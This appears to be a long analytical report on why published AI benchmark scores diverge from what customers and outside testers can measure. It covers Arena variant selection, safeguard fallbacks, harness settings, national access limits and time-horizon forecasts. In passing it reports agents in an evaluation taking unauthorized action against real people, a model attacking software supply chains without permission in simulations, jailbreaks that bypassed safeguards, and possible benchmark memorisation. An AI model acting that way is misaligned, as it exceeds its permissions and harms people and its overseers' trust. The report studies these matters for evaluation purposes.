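*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena under code names and did not have to publish all the scores. The researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On the main leaderboard they counted 27 variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. These counts are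 approximate because models can misidentify their makers.

Suppose a company enters several identical copies of a model. Each copy's score will be a little too high or too low, depending on which voters and requests it happens to get. The company then publishes only the highest, which is probably one of the lucky ones. In mathematical terms, let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one copy scores *x* or less. The chance that all *N* copies score *x* or less is *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times, which is smaller unless *F*(*x*) is 0 or 1. High values are therefore more likely for the best of *N* scores than for a single score, and its average is higher too. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gain is roughly:

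expected gain ≈ *σ* × √(2 ln *N*)

After 3,000 votes, *σ* is about 6.3 points, so the formula gives 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical copies. The formula gives somewhat too high a result for numbers like these, and the exact average is nearer 14 points.

Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked, on Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena's operators replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. They were right, but a company can exploit that noise if it is able to publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

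Variants usually also differ in real ability, which widens the spread of scores and increases the gain from choosing the best. Published estimates of this gain vary widely, even within the same paper.

| Estimate | Variants tested | Expected gain | Are the variants identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 points | No |
| Singh and colleagues, main text and appendix | 20 | About 50 points | No |
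| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | 17.7 points | Yes |
| Arena's operators | 50 | About 11 points | Yes |

The figure of 100 points for 10 variants doesn't fit the paper's own account of the simulation, which gives 50 points for 20 variants. The 50-point figure is safer to use.

Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of abilities in their simulation arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that they had confused luck with real differences between models, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. These objections have considerable merit. For a company to gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants, the variants' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 26 points. With 3,000 votes for each variant, only about 3 of the 50 points would then come from luck, and the other 47 from voters' real preference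 for that variant.

But those 47 points apply only to the variant that voters saw. If a company publishes that variant's score and releases a different model, all 50 points are misleading. Something like this happened in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard and puzzled users who didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini reports that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

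A model can also get better at pleasing Arena's voters without becoming more capable. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. As that data's share of the training mix went from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena requests. Its score on MMLU, a general test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that the Arena-based test used only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so it is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment still suggests that a developer can make a model much better at one kind of request without making it better generally.

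The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that only certain companies knew they could enter several. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

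New votes correct for the luck that helped a variant win, because they weren't used to choose it. If a variant's score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will roughly halve the error, and counting only the new votes removes it at once. But new votes can't correct a released model's score if voters are still judging a different model.

### What a retest at general availability can settle

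Once anyone can use a model, outsiders can test it at the settings customers can buy. Epoch AI did this for o3 within days of its release, and the 10% it measured was much more useful to a customer than the 25% OpenAI reported. Scores also vary by chance from one run to the next, so a developer that published its luckiest early score can't count on a retest matching it.

A lower score in a retest doesn't prove that the early score was false or explain why the two differ. To find the cause, a tester has to change one thing at a time. For o3, that would have meant giving both versions the same number of attempts at the same puzzles, then repeating the test with a preview that had not trained on ARC puzzles. Outsiders could test only the released version because OpenAI never offered the preview to customers. AISI could say more about Mythos Preview because it had given both checkpoints the same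 attack with the same token limit.

Detecting small differences takes more runs than most evaluators have made. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, instead of 10, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. On 100 puzzles, a gap of less than about 13 points between two models could easily be luck, though a tester can detect smaller gaps by comparing the models' answers puzzle by puzzle.

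A retest also cannot show how the early users' version behaved if the developer has since replaced it. Unless the developer keeps the old checkpoint available, outsiders' only evidence about that version is the results from the early-access period.

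## What do ordinary users not see after a public launch?

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched one new model under two names. Anybody could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic says both have the same weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The two versions differ in their safeguards.

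The launch let outsiders test much of what Anthropic had kept from them since April. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Fable 5 scored 80%, slightly above Mythos Preview's 77.8%. But the public still could not measure the abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback to another model.

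Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously to launch sooner. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8. Even so, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback to another model. For the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says most apps send flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

Security teams and life scientists can apply for the other configuration, Mythos 5.2, through two verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2, so vetting rather than price keeps ordinary customers out. Some companies also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for finding flaws in code, which runs on the model. They receive only the tool's findings about their own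 software.

How much the safeguards change a score depends on the subject of the test.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Writing attacks on known Firefox flaws | 88.4% | Not published | 8.8% |

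Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers fired so consistently that its results would have nearly matched those of Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. An ordinary customer who ran the Firefox test would probably have measured a success rate near 9%, although the underlying model could reach 88%.

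That customer would have known about the fallback, but for the first few days one of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible. If a request concerned the development of leading AI models, the system made the model less effective without telling the user. Anyone testing Fable 5 on AI research could have recorded a poor result without being able to tell that a safeguard had caused it. Anthropic reasoned that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so an invisible one could be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. After an outcry, the company apologised and switched to a visible fallback, as Willison (2026) describes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

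### What OpenAI keeps back

OpenAI also reserves some abilities after a public launch, but it often uses the same name for a model whatever its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for both hacking and biological and chemical risk, and says the company can continue to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities for "trusted defenders". Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

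The public could use GPT-6 Astra for defensive work such as checking code for security, but its safeguards blocked it from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Yet OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench in its launch post. The score may well be accurate, but most people who read it and bought Astra could not use the ability it measured.

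Astra's safeguards can also interfere with tests that have nothing to do with hacking. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop unrelated work, including long agentic tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the flagged action, but through the API the task stops. Most outside testers run automated tests through the API, so they may record a failure where a ChatGPT or Codex user could have let the model continue.

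Readers can easily miss these differences in a table of results. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, in that model's column, but a small label shows that the score belongs to Mythos 5.2. In the same row, the Fable 5.1 column has a score for Mythos 5.1, the Opus 5.5 column has a score for a version without safeguards, and the GPT-6 Astra column has a score for GPT-6 Cyber. Anyone who copied the row without the labels would credit four public models with results that ordinary customers can't get from them. The comparison between the two companies is also weak because their scores come from different tasks.

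### Correcting a score for redirected questions

If testers know how often a weaker model answered instead, they can partly correct for it. Suppose a public model scores 80% on a test, but its safeguards sent 15% of the questions to a weaker model, which got half of them right. The weaker model contributed 7.5 of the 80 points. The other 72.5 came from the stronger model, which answered the remaining 85% of the questions and so got about 85% of those right.

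In general, let *T* be the overall score, *r* the share of questions redirected, and *w* the weaker model's score on them. Then:

stronger model's score on the questions it answered = (*T* − *rw*) / (1 − *r*)

A tester needs detailed logs to find *r* and *w*. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, records which model produced each answer, but only if the tester has switched on fallbacks. Otherwise a refused task typically scores zero, which AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Three careful testers could therefore score the model in this example at 72.5% by counting redirected questions as failures, 80% by letting the weaker model answer them, or 85% by leaving them out.

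The figure of 85% describes only the questions that the stronger model answered. On the whole test it might have scored anything from 72.5% to 87.5%, because nobody saw its answers to the other 15%. The safeguards redirect questions by subject rather than at random, so 85% may be a poor estimate for the whole test. If the redirected questions were all about hacking and the rest were about history and spreadsheets, the stronger model's answers to the rest would not show whether it could answer all of the hacking questions or none of them.

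The correction therefore fails when a tester wants to measure the dangerous ability itself. In a test of only hacking tasks, *r* is close to 1, so the formula divides one tiny number by another. On ExploitBench, the correction would have used only the three attempts that the classifiers didn't flag.

Even on a more ordinary test, the correction can be inaccurate. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on those trials at its usual rate of 82.7%, the formula gives Fable 5 a score of 84.7% on the others. But Mythos 5, the same model without interruptions, scored 88%. Luck could explain a gap this small. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse because it had to finish work that another model had started. If Fable 5 did score 88% on the unflagged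 trials, only about 70% of the flagged ones succeeded.

One risky question can also change which model answers the harmless ones after it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests in it that allow fallbacks go straight to that model for about an hour. If a tester puts fifty questions into one conversation and the third triggers a safeguard, the fallback model may answer the remaining forty-seven instead of the model being tested.

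### What the best settings cost

Besides safeguards, effort settings can make a published score differ from an ordinary customer's experience. Anthropic generally shows each model's score at its highest effort setting, which many customers don't use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card instead shows how scores change with effort, so readers can look up the setting they would pay for.

Running a model at higher effort doesn't always improve its results much. On CursorBench, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 70.5% at maximum effort and cost $17.32 per task, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Claude Opus 5 scored 70% for $8.23. Several copies of a model working together can do better than one. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for obscure facts, Mythos 5 scored 88% alone and 93.3% in a multi-agent setup. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode that also splits work among several agents. Even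 when no safeguards are involved, a customer who uses one agent at a middling setting may get noticeably worse results than the headline score suggests.

A subscription may not include the best model. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans for only two weeks after launch, then charge extra for it until the company had enough computing capacity. Fable 5.2 now comes with the paid plans, but Anthropic does not list free users among those who get it.

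Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given time, can change a model's test score. If a safeguard redirects a request to a weaker model and the tester has already reached that model's limit, the API returns a refusal. A tester with a low limit who runs many questions at once could get more refusals, and a lower score, than a large customer running the same test.

Cost also determines who can check the top results. At $17.32 per task, a test with 500 tasks would cost about $8,700 to run once and more than $43,000 to run five times, the number of trials Anthropic normally averages. Testing Opus 4.8 on its puzzles took ARC Prize over its $10,000 limit. By September it was spending far more, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, at six effort levels in two harnesses, with a combined cost of about $358,000. METR can test expensive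 models partly because developers give it free tokens. A university group without that help would probably have to use lower settings or fewer tasks.

Contracts seem to be a smaller obstacle once a model is public. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict using Claude to help develop competing AI models, and the classifier for such requests sometimes blocks harmless machine-learning work too. That could hinder someone measuring how well Fable does AI research. But no similar restriction appears to stop customers from publishing scores, including embarrassing ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reported that the model scored 1.5%.

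### Two scores for Astra

In ARC Prize's September results, GPT-6 Astra's performance depended heavily on whether it ran in the standard harness or in the one adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves more of the model's earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
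| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the adapted harness, effort made little difference to the score, and the lowest score was far above the highest in the standard harness. The highest effort level also cost the least in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that works out a game sooner needs fewer steps to finish it.

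OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the low score came partly from settings. One of its two changes kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for everyone to keep comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable, and since September ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses.

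ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, which can make progress look faster than it was. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July, GPT-6 at almost 100% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in the adapted harness in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. That is still a very large improvement in two months, but about 37 points of the apparent jump from July to September came from the change of harness.

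Here the standard test may understate what customers can get. A programmer who builds a product on Astra and switches on the same two features will probably get results closer to the adapted score, though results may be closer to the standard score if the features are left off.

### When the safeguarded score is the right one

For most buyers, the 80% in the earlier example is the right number because they will use the whole system, including the safeguards and the weaker model behind them. They can't buy the version that the corrected score of 85% describes. Most of the scores Anthropic publishes for Fable also measure the whole system. A test with the safeguards switched off wouldn't show a company whether the product it can buy will handle its accounts.

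But users can't learn much about their own likely experience from a single safeguarded average, because few of them are average. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions involved a fallback, compared with 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials, so a safeguarded score on that test probably reflects more interruptions than most people encounter. It probably reflects fewer than a biologist encountered in June, when most questions about biology went to Opus 4.8.

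The safeguarded score also does not measure the danger if the safeguards fail. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, people working for a reward found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards, but AISI made progress towards one during a short first test. An attacker who succeeded, or who stole the model's weights, would have the model that wrote working attacks in 88% of the Firefox trials. Anyone tracking how fast AI is improving also needs the 88% figure, because approved organisations are using that model.

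Safeguards also change between versions, which makes safeguarded scores hard to compare over time. Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws and reduced the false alarms that Fable 5 had at launch. If Fable 5.1 does better on a security test, part of the gain may come from looser safeguards. Outsiders could separate that part from improvements in the model if Anthropic published scores with and without safeguards, and the share of trials that fell back, as it did for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. It could not do the same for hacking tests without revealing how much the safeguards limited the public version, but it published Mythos 5's scores on those tests anyway.

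## What is lost when access depends on country?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

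### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government's letter did not specify the security problem, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

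Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could easily get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some independent experts also thought the government was overrating the models. Alex Stamos, who helped coordinate a letter to the Commerce Secretary, told Tech Policy Press that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not an "unbeatable cyber God".

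Access returned in two steps. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The partners were all US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

During the complete shutdown, outsiders could collect no new evidence about either model. The partial return was better for American defenders but gave a skewed view, because only they could produce new results.

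Fable 5 also had different safeguards when it returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programming scores from 10 June and 2 July therefore come from two different systems called Fable 5, and a lower score in July might only reflect the new classifier.

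A future order could divide testers more sharply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, an American at a university could have published a result that a foreign colleague there was not allowed to verify.

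### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

AISI, the British government's testing body, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its 1 September launch, although comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

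OpenAI did let AISI test its new model, GPT-6 Astra, before the public release, a British government spokesperson told ITPro for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these launches, but neither company confirmed it. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its decision.

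The companies said very little about any of this in public.

| News report | What the companies said | What the governments said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch | Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had the model, but did not explain why AISI had been left out | AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access; the Cabinet Office said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic |
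| The White House asked both companies to make AISI wait for US tests | Both declined to comment | An unnamed US official defended the policy; a British official confirmed the report |
| The White House reversed its decision | Neither commented immediately | Britain's AI minister said AISI would keep its early access |

It's still unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. The first reports described it as Anthropic's choice, but Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, which suggests the government had some say. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the US official's claim that reviewing models before the UK institute (AISI) had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing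 it.

The October agreement may not last. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent any outcome is (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and says organisations can apply for it through recently expanded programmes for security work and biomedical research (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

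### A gap at the end of a series

AISI's tests are useful partly because the institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and gives successive models the same tasks. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a trend in these skills that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from barely being able to begin a simulated attack on a company's network to completing over half of its steps, for about £65 per attempt.

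How much a missing model damages such a series depends on its position. Suppose an evaluator tests four models released at equal intervals and fits a straight line to their scores. If the second model is missing, the standard error of the line's slope rises by only about 4%, because the evaluator can roughly estimate the missing score from the models on either side. If the newest model is missing, the standard error rises by 58%. Mythos 5.1 was the newest Mythos model in September and October, so its absence did the most damage then. Once AISI tests a later one, the gap will matter much less, though if scores have jumped suddenly, it will be hard to tell which version was responsible.

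AISI could not fill the gap by buying access to the public Fable 5.1, because the model's safeguards would have interfered with any hacking test. AISI lost less with Opus 5.5, since it could test the public model from launch day. It would have missed only the weeks before launch and any version with looser safeguards.

Some of the loss may come later, when AISI needs Mythos 5.1's score to recognise that models anyone can download have caught up with it. In July, AISI found that two leading models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, downloadable models will reach Mythos 5.1's level between January and April 2027. AISI can still test Mythos 5.1 on the same tasks if Anthropic keeps the old version available and agrees to the test.

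### A second government's check

When AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, the US government could still test it, and was testing more models than before. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the government announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said its older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing. After the June dispute, Anthropic also promised US agencies wider early access and help from some of its staff.

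But a second evaluator can catch what the first one misses. Suppose each has a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous ability. The chance that both overlook it is 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they use the same methods and always make the same mistakes. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested some models jointly since 2024, so the real benefit is probably in between. The Next Web quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, as saying that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so the benefit may still be large.

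The two governments also have different interests. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that by August the US government was approving the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, although the White House called participation voluntary. A government that both tests a model and decides who may use it has reason to defend its decisions. The Trump administration had also declined to publish its AI security framework, and groups on the left and right asked it to do so in a letter described in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

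AISI publishes many of its findings, including unwelcome ones that readers would not learn from a private American review. On 28 September it reported that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

### Systems that American partners don't run

An evaluator abroad can repeat a standard test, but local engineers know systems that those tests leave out. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that Mythos, when used without specialist help, was probably weakest on unusual software such as older embedded systems. An attacker who knew those systems could supply the missing knowledge. Fifty well-chosen companies can't replace control-system engineers, medical-device specialists and people who work with less common languages and software, so the essay recommends giving such researchers structured access.

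If a model does badly when an American generalist tests it on European railway signalling, the result is weak evidence of what a signalling engineer could do with the model. And if only American partners have the model, probably nobody will test it on European signalling.

Europe got some access, but late. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

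Ordinary regional delays usually do less damage. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to paying ChatGPT users in the United States and many other countries on 9 December 2024, but not in the European Union or the United Kingdom until 28 February 2025. For nearly three months, people there could not check Sora's results themselves, but they could read tests by ordinary users elsewhere. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left Europe out because Sora was too capable.

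A country limit may also apply to only one access tier. tbreak reports that customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable 5.1 at launch, while Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations.

### Who counts as a legitimate researcher?

The White House said it made the September request to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. Anthropic made much the same argument for giving defenders Mythos Preview first, and it reasonably supports a short wait. But even a short wait can use up much of the time a tester has before launch. If a model is ready four weeks before launch and American testers take the first three, AISI has one week left, whereas both would have four weeks if they tested at the same time.

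Every additional tester adds some risk. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident and later tightened its security. American testers face the same risk, so the incident is a better argument for strict security rules than for choosing testers by country.

Export law lets a government act within hours, which matters if a model is dangerous. But it sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they can be trusted. The June order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, and its wording would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5.

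*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that access tiers can be useful, partly because developers can give vetted experts versions without guardrails. It objects to tiers with no published criteria and no way to appeal. It contrasts the American system, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews, with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators a published legal power to request information and evaluate models.

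Vetting people is harder across borders. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in an April 2026 TIME article that "legitimate" researchers are harder to define outside US institutions, which raises concerns about fairness to international researchers. The article, reprinted by Jaano Junction as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, includes the example of GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to organisations with strong internal controls against misuse. A developer in San Francisco may know how to check an American university's controls but have little idea how to check those of a small laboratory in Nairobi.

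Batalis's point helps explain why that laboratory might wait longer, but it doesn't justify excluding AISI. AISI is a government body that Anthropic had trusted with earlier models, so nobody needed to work out whether it was legitimate.

AISI's weakness was that its access was voluntary. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might have forced Anthropic to choose between selling in Britain and following Washington's request, but it could not have overridden an American export order. In the University of Surrey's paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access from one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. For AISI, such a guarantee would need to cover models that are not yet on sale.

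## How well can people without access judge a model?

Researchers who can't use a model can still estimate its abilities from what its developer publishes. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published the model's scores on many well-known tests, but METR did not publish a time horizon for it until 8 May. In the meantime, several forecasters estimated the model's 50% time horizon from the published material, and their estimates ranged from 16 to 87 hours.

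### From scores to hours

The lowest estimate came from Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, who combined many test scores into one. The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and a computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

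*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for putting models on one scale even if they have scores on different tests. In this method, *a* measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

Donahue used developers' self-reported scores, including ten for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's combined score was 186.6, compared with 177.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Donahue fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the METR time horizon for 14 newer models that had both a horizon and a combined score. On that line, the horizon doubles about every 11 points, which gives Mythos Preview an estimated horizon of about 16 hours.

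The line fits those 14 models well. When Donahue left out one model at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 9%. But Mythos Preview scored higher than all of them, so its estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Six kinds of curve, fitted to a larger set of 19 models, gave estimates between 7.7 and 27.1 hours. The line also puts Opus 4.6 at about 9 hours, although METR had measured 12. If Mythos Preview exceeded the line's estimate by the same proportion, its horizon would be about 22 hours.

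Another forecaster used only SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on it and Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%. The forecaster estimated how long the tasks take people from the times at which programmers had saved their changes, and assumed that these lengths follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. METR's success curves for recent models have similar slopes, so the forecaster used the average slope and calculated the time horizon that would give an average success rate of 93.9% over all the tasks, which was 34 hours. The same method gave 6 hours for Opus 4.6, half of METR's figure of 12 hours. Multiplying METR's figure by the ratio between the forecaster's two estimates would give 69 hours for Mythos Preview.

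The two highest estimates used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* took the scores from a published graph, fitted a line to METR's horizons much as Donahue had, and estimated a horizon of 40 hours.

The estimate of 87 hours was based instead on the speed of progress. By one of Anthropic's calculations, its models had improved 4.28 times as fast since Opus 4.6 as before. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so progress in those two months equaled about 8.6 months at the old pace. If the time horizon had been doubling every three months, that makes 2.86 doublings, and 12 hours × 2^2.86 is about 87 hours.

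Small changes in these inputs change the estimate a lot. Anthropic's calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.86 times if the faster period starts at Opus 4.5. That model had a time horizon of 4.9 hours and came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, so the same arithmetic gives about 32 hours. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Starting from the low or high end of that interval would change the 87-hour estimate to 38 or 480 hours.

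### Why a nearly perfect score converts badly

Donahue also estimated 11 hours from SWE-bench Verified alone, using the same 93.9% score from which the other forecaster got 34 hours. Donahue's line gives every percentage point the same weight, while the other method gives much more weight to points near the top.

To see why, suppose that all the tasks in a test take a person the same time *t*, and set the steepness *β* in METR's formula to 1. The time horizon is then:

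*h* = *t* × *P* / (1 − *P*)

A rise in the success rate *P* from 80% to 82% lengthens the horizon by 14%. A rise from 94% to 96% lengthens it by 53%, and one from 96% to 98% doubles it. When a test is nearly saturated, a few questions can therefore change a model's apparent horizon from one day to two days.

Faulty questions also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. *How good is Mythos?* describes an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some required a function name that the instructions didn't give. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are therefore faulty, and without luck or memorised answers a model might be unable to score above 83.6%. Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the faulty problems. Anthropic says memorisation is not the main reason for the model's improvement, but the post describes this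 as hard to believe for SWE-bench Verified.

The formula gives no sensible horizon for a score above the highest a model could honestly reach. Even with a milder limit of 95%, Mythos Preview would have solved 98.8% of the solvable problems, and its horizon would be 5.5 times as long as with no limit. Nobody knows the real limit, which is why the forecaster who got 34 hours had kept the method unpublished. Donahue adds that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already found SWE-bench Verified unhelpful for predicting time horizons.

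### How the estimates compare with METR's

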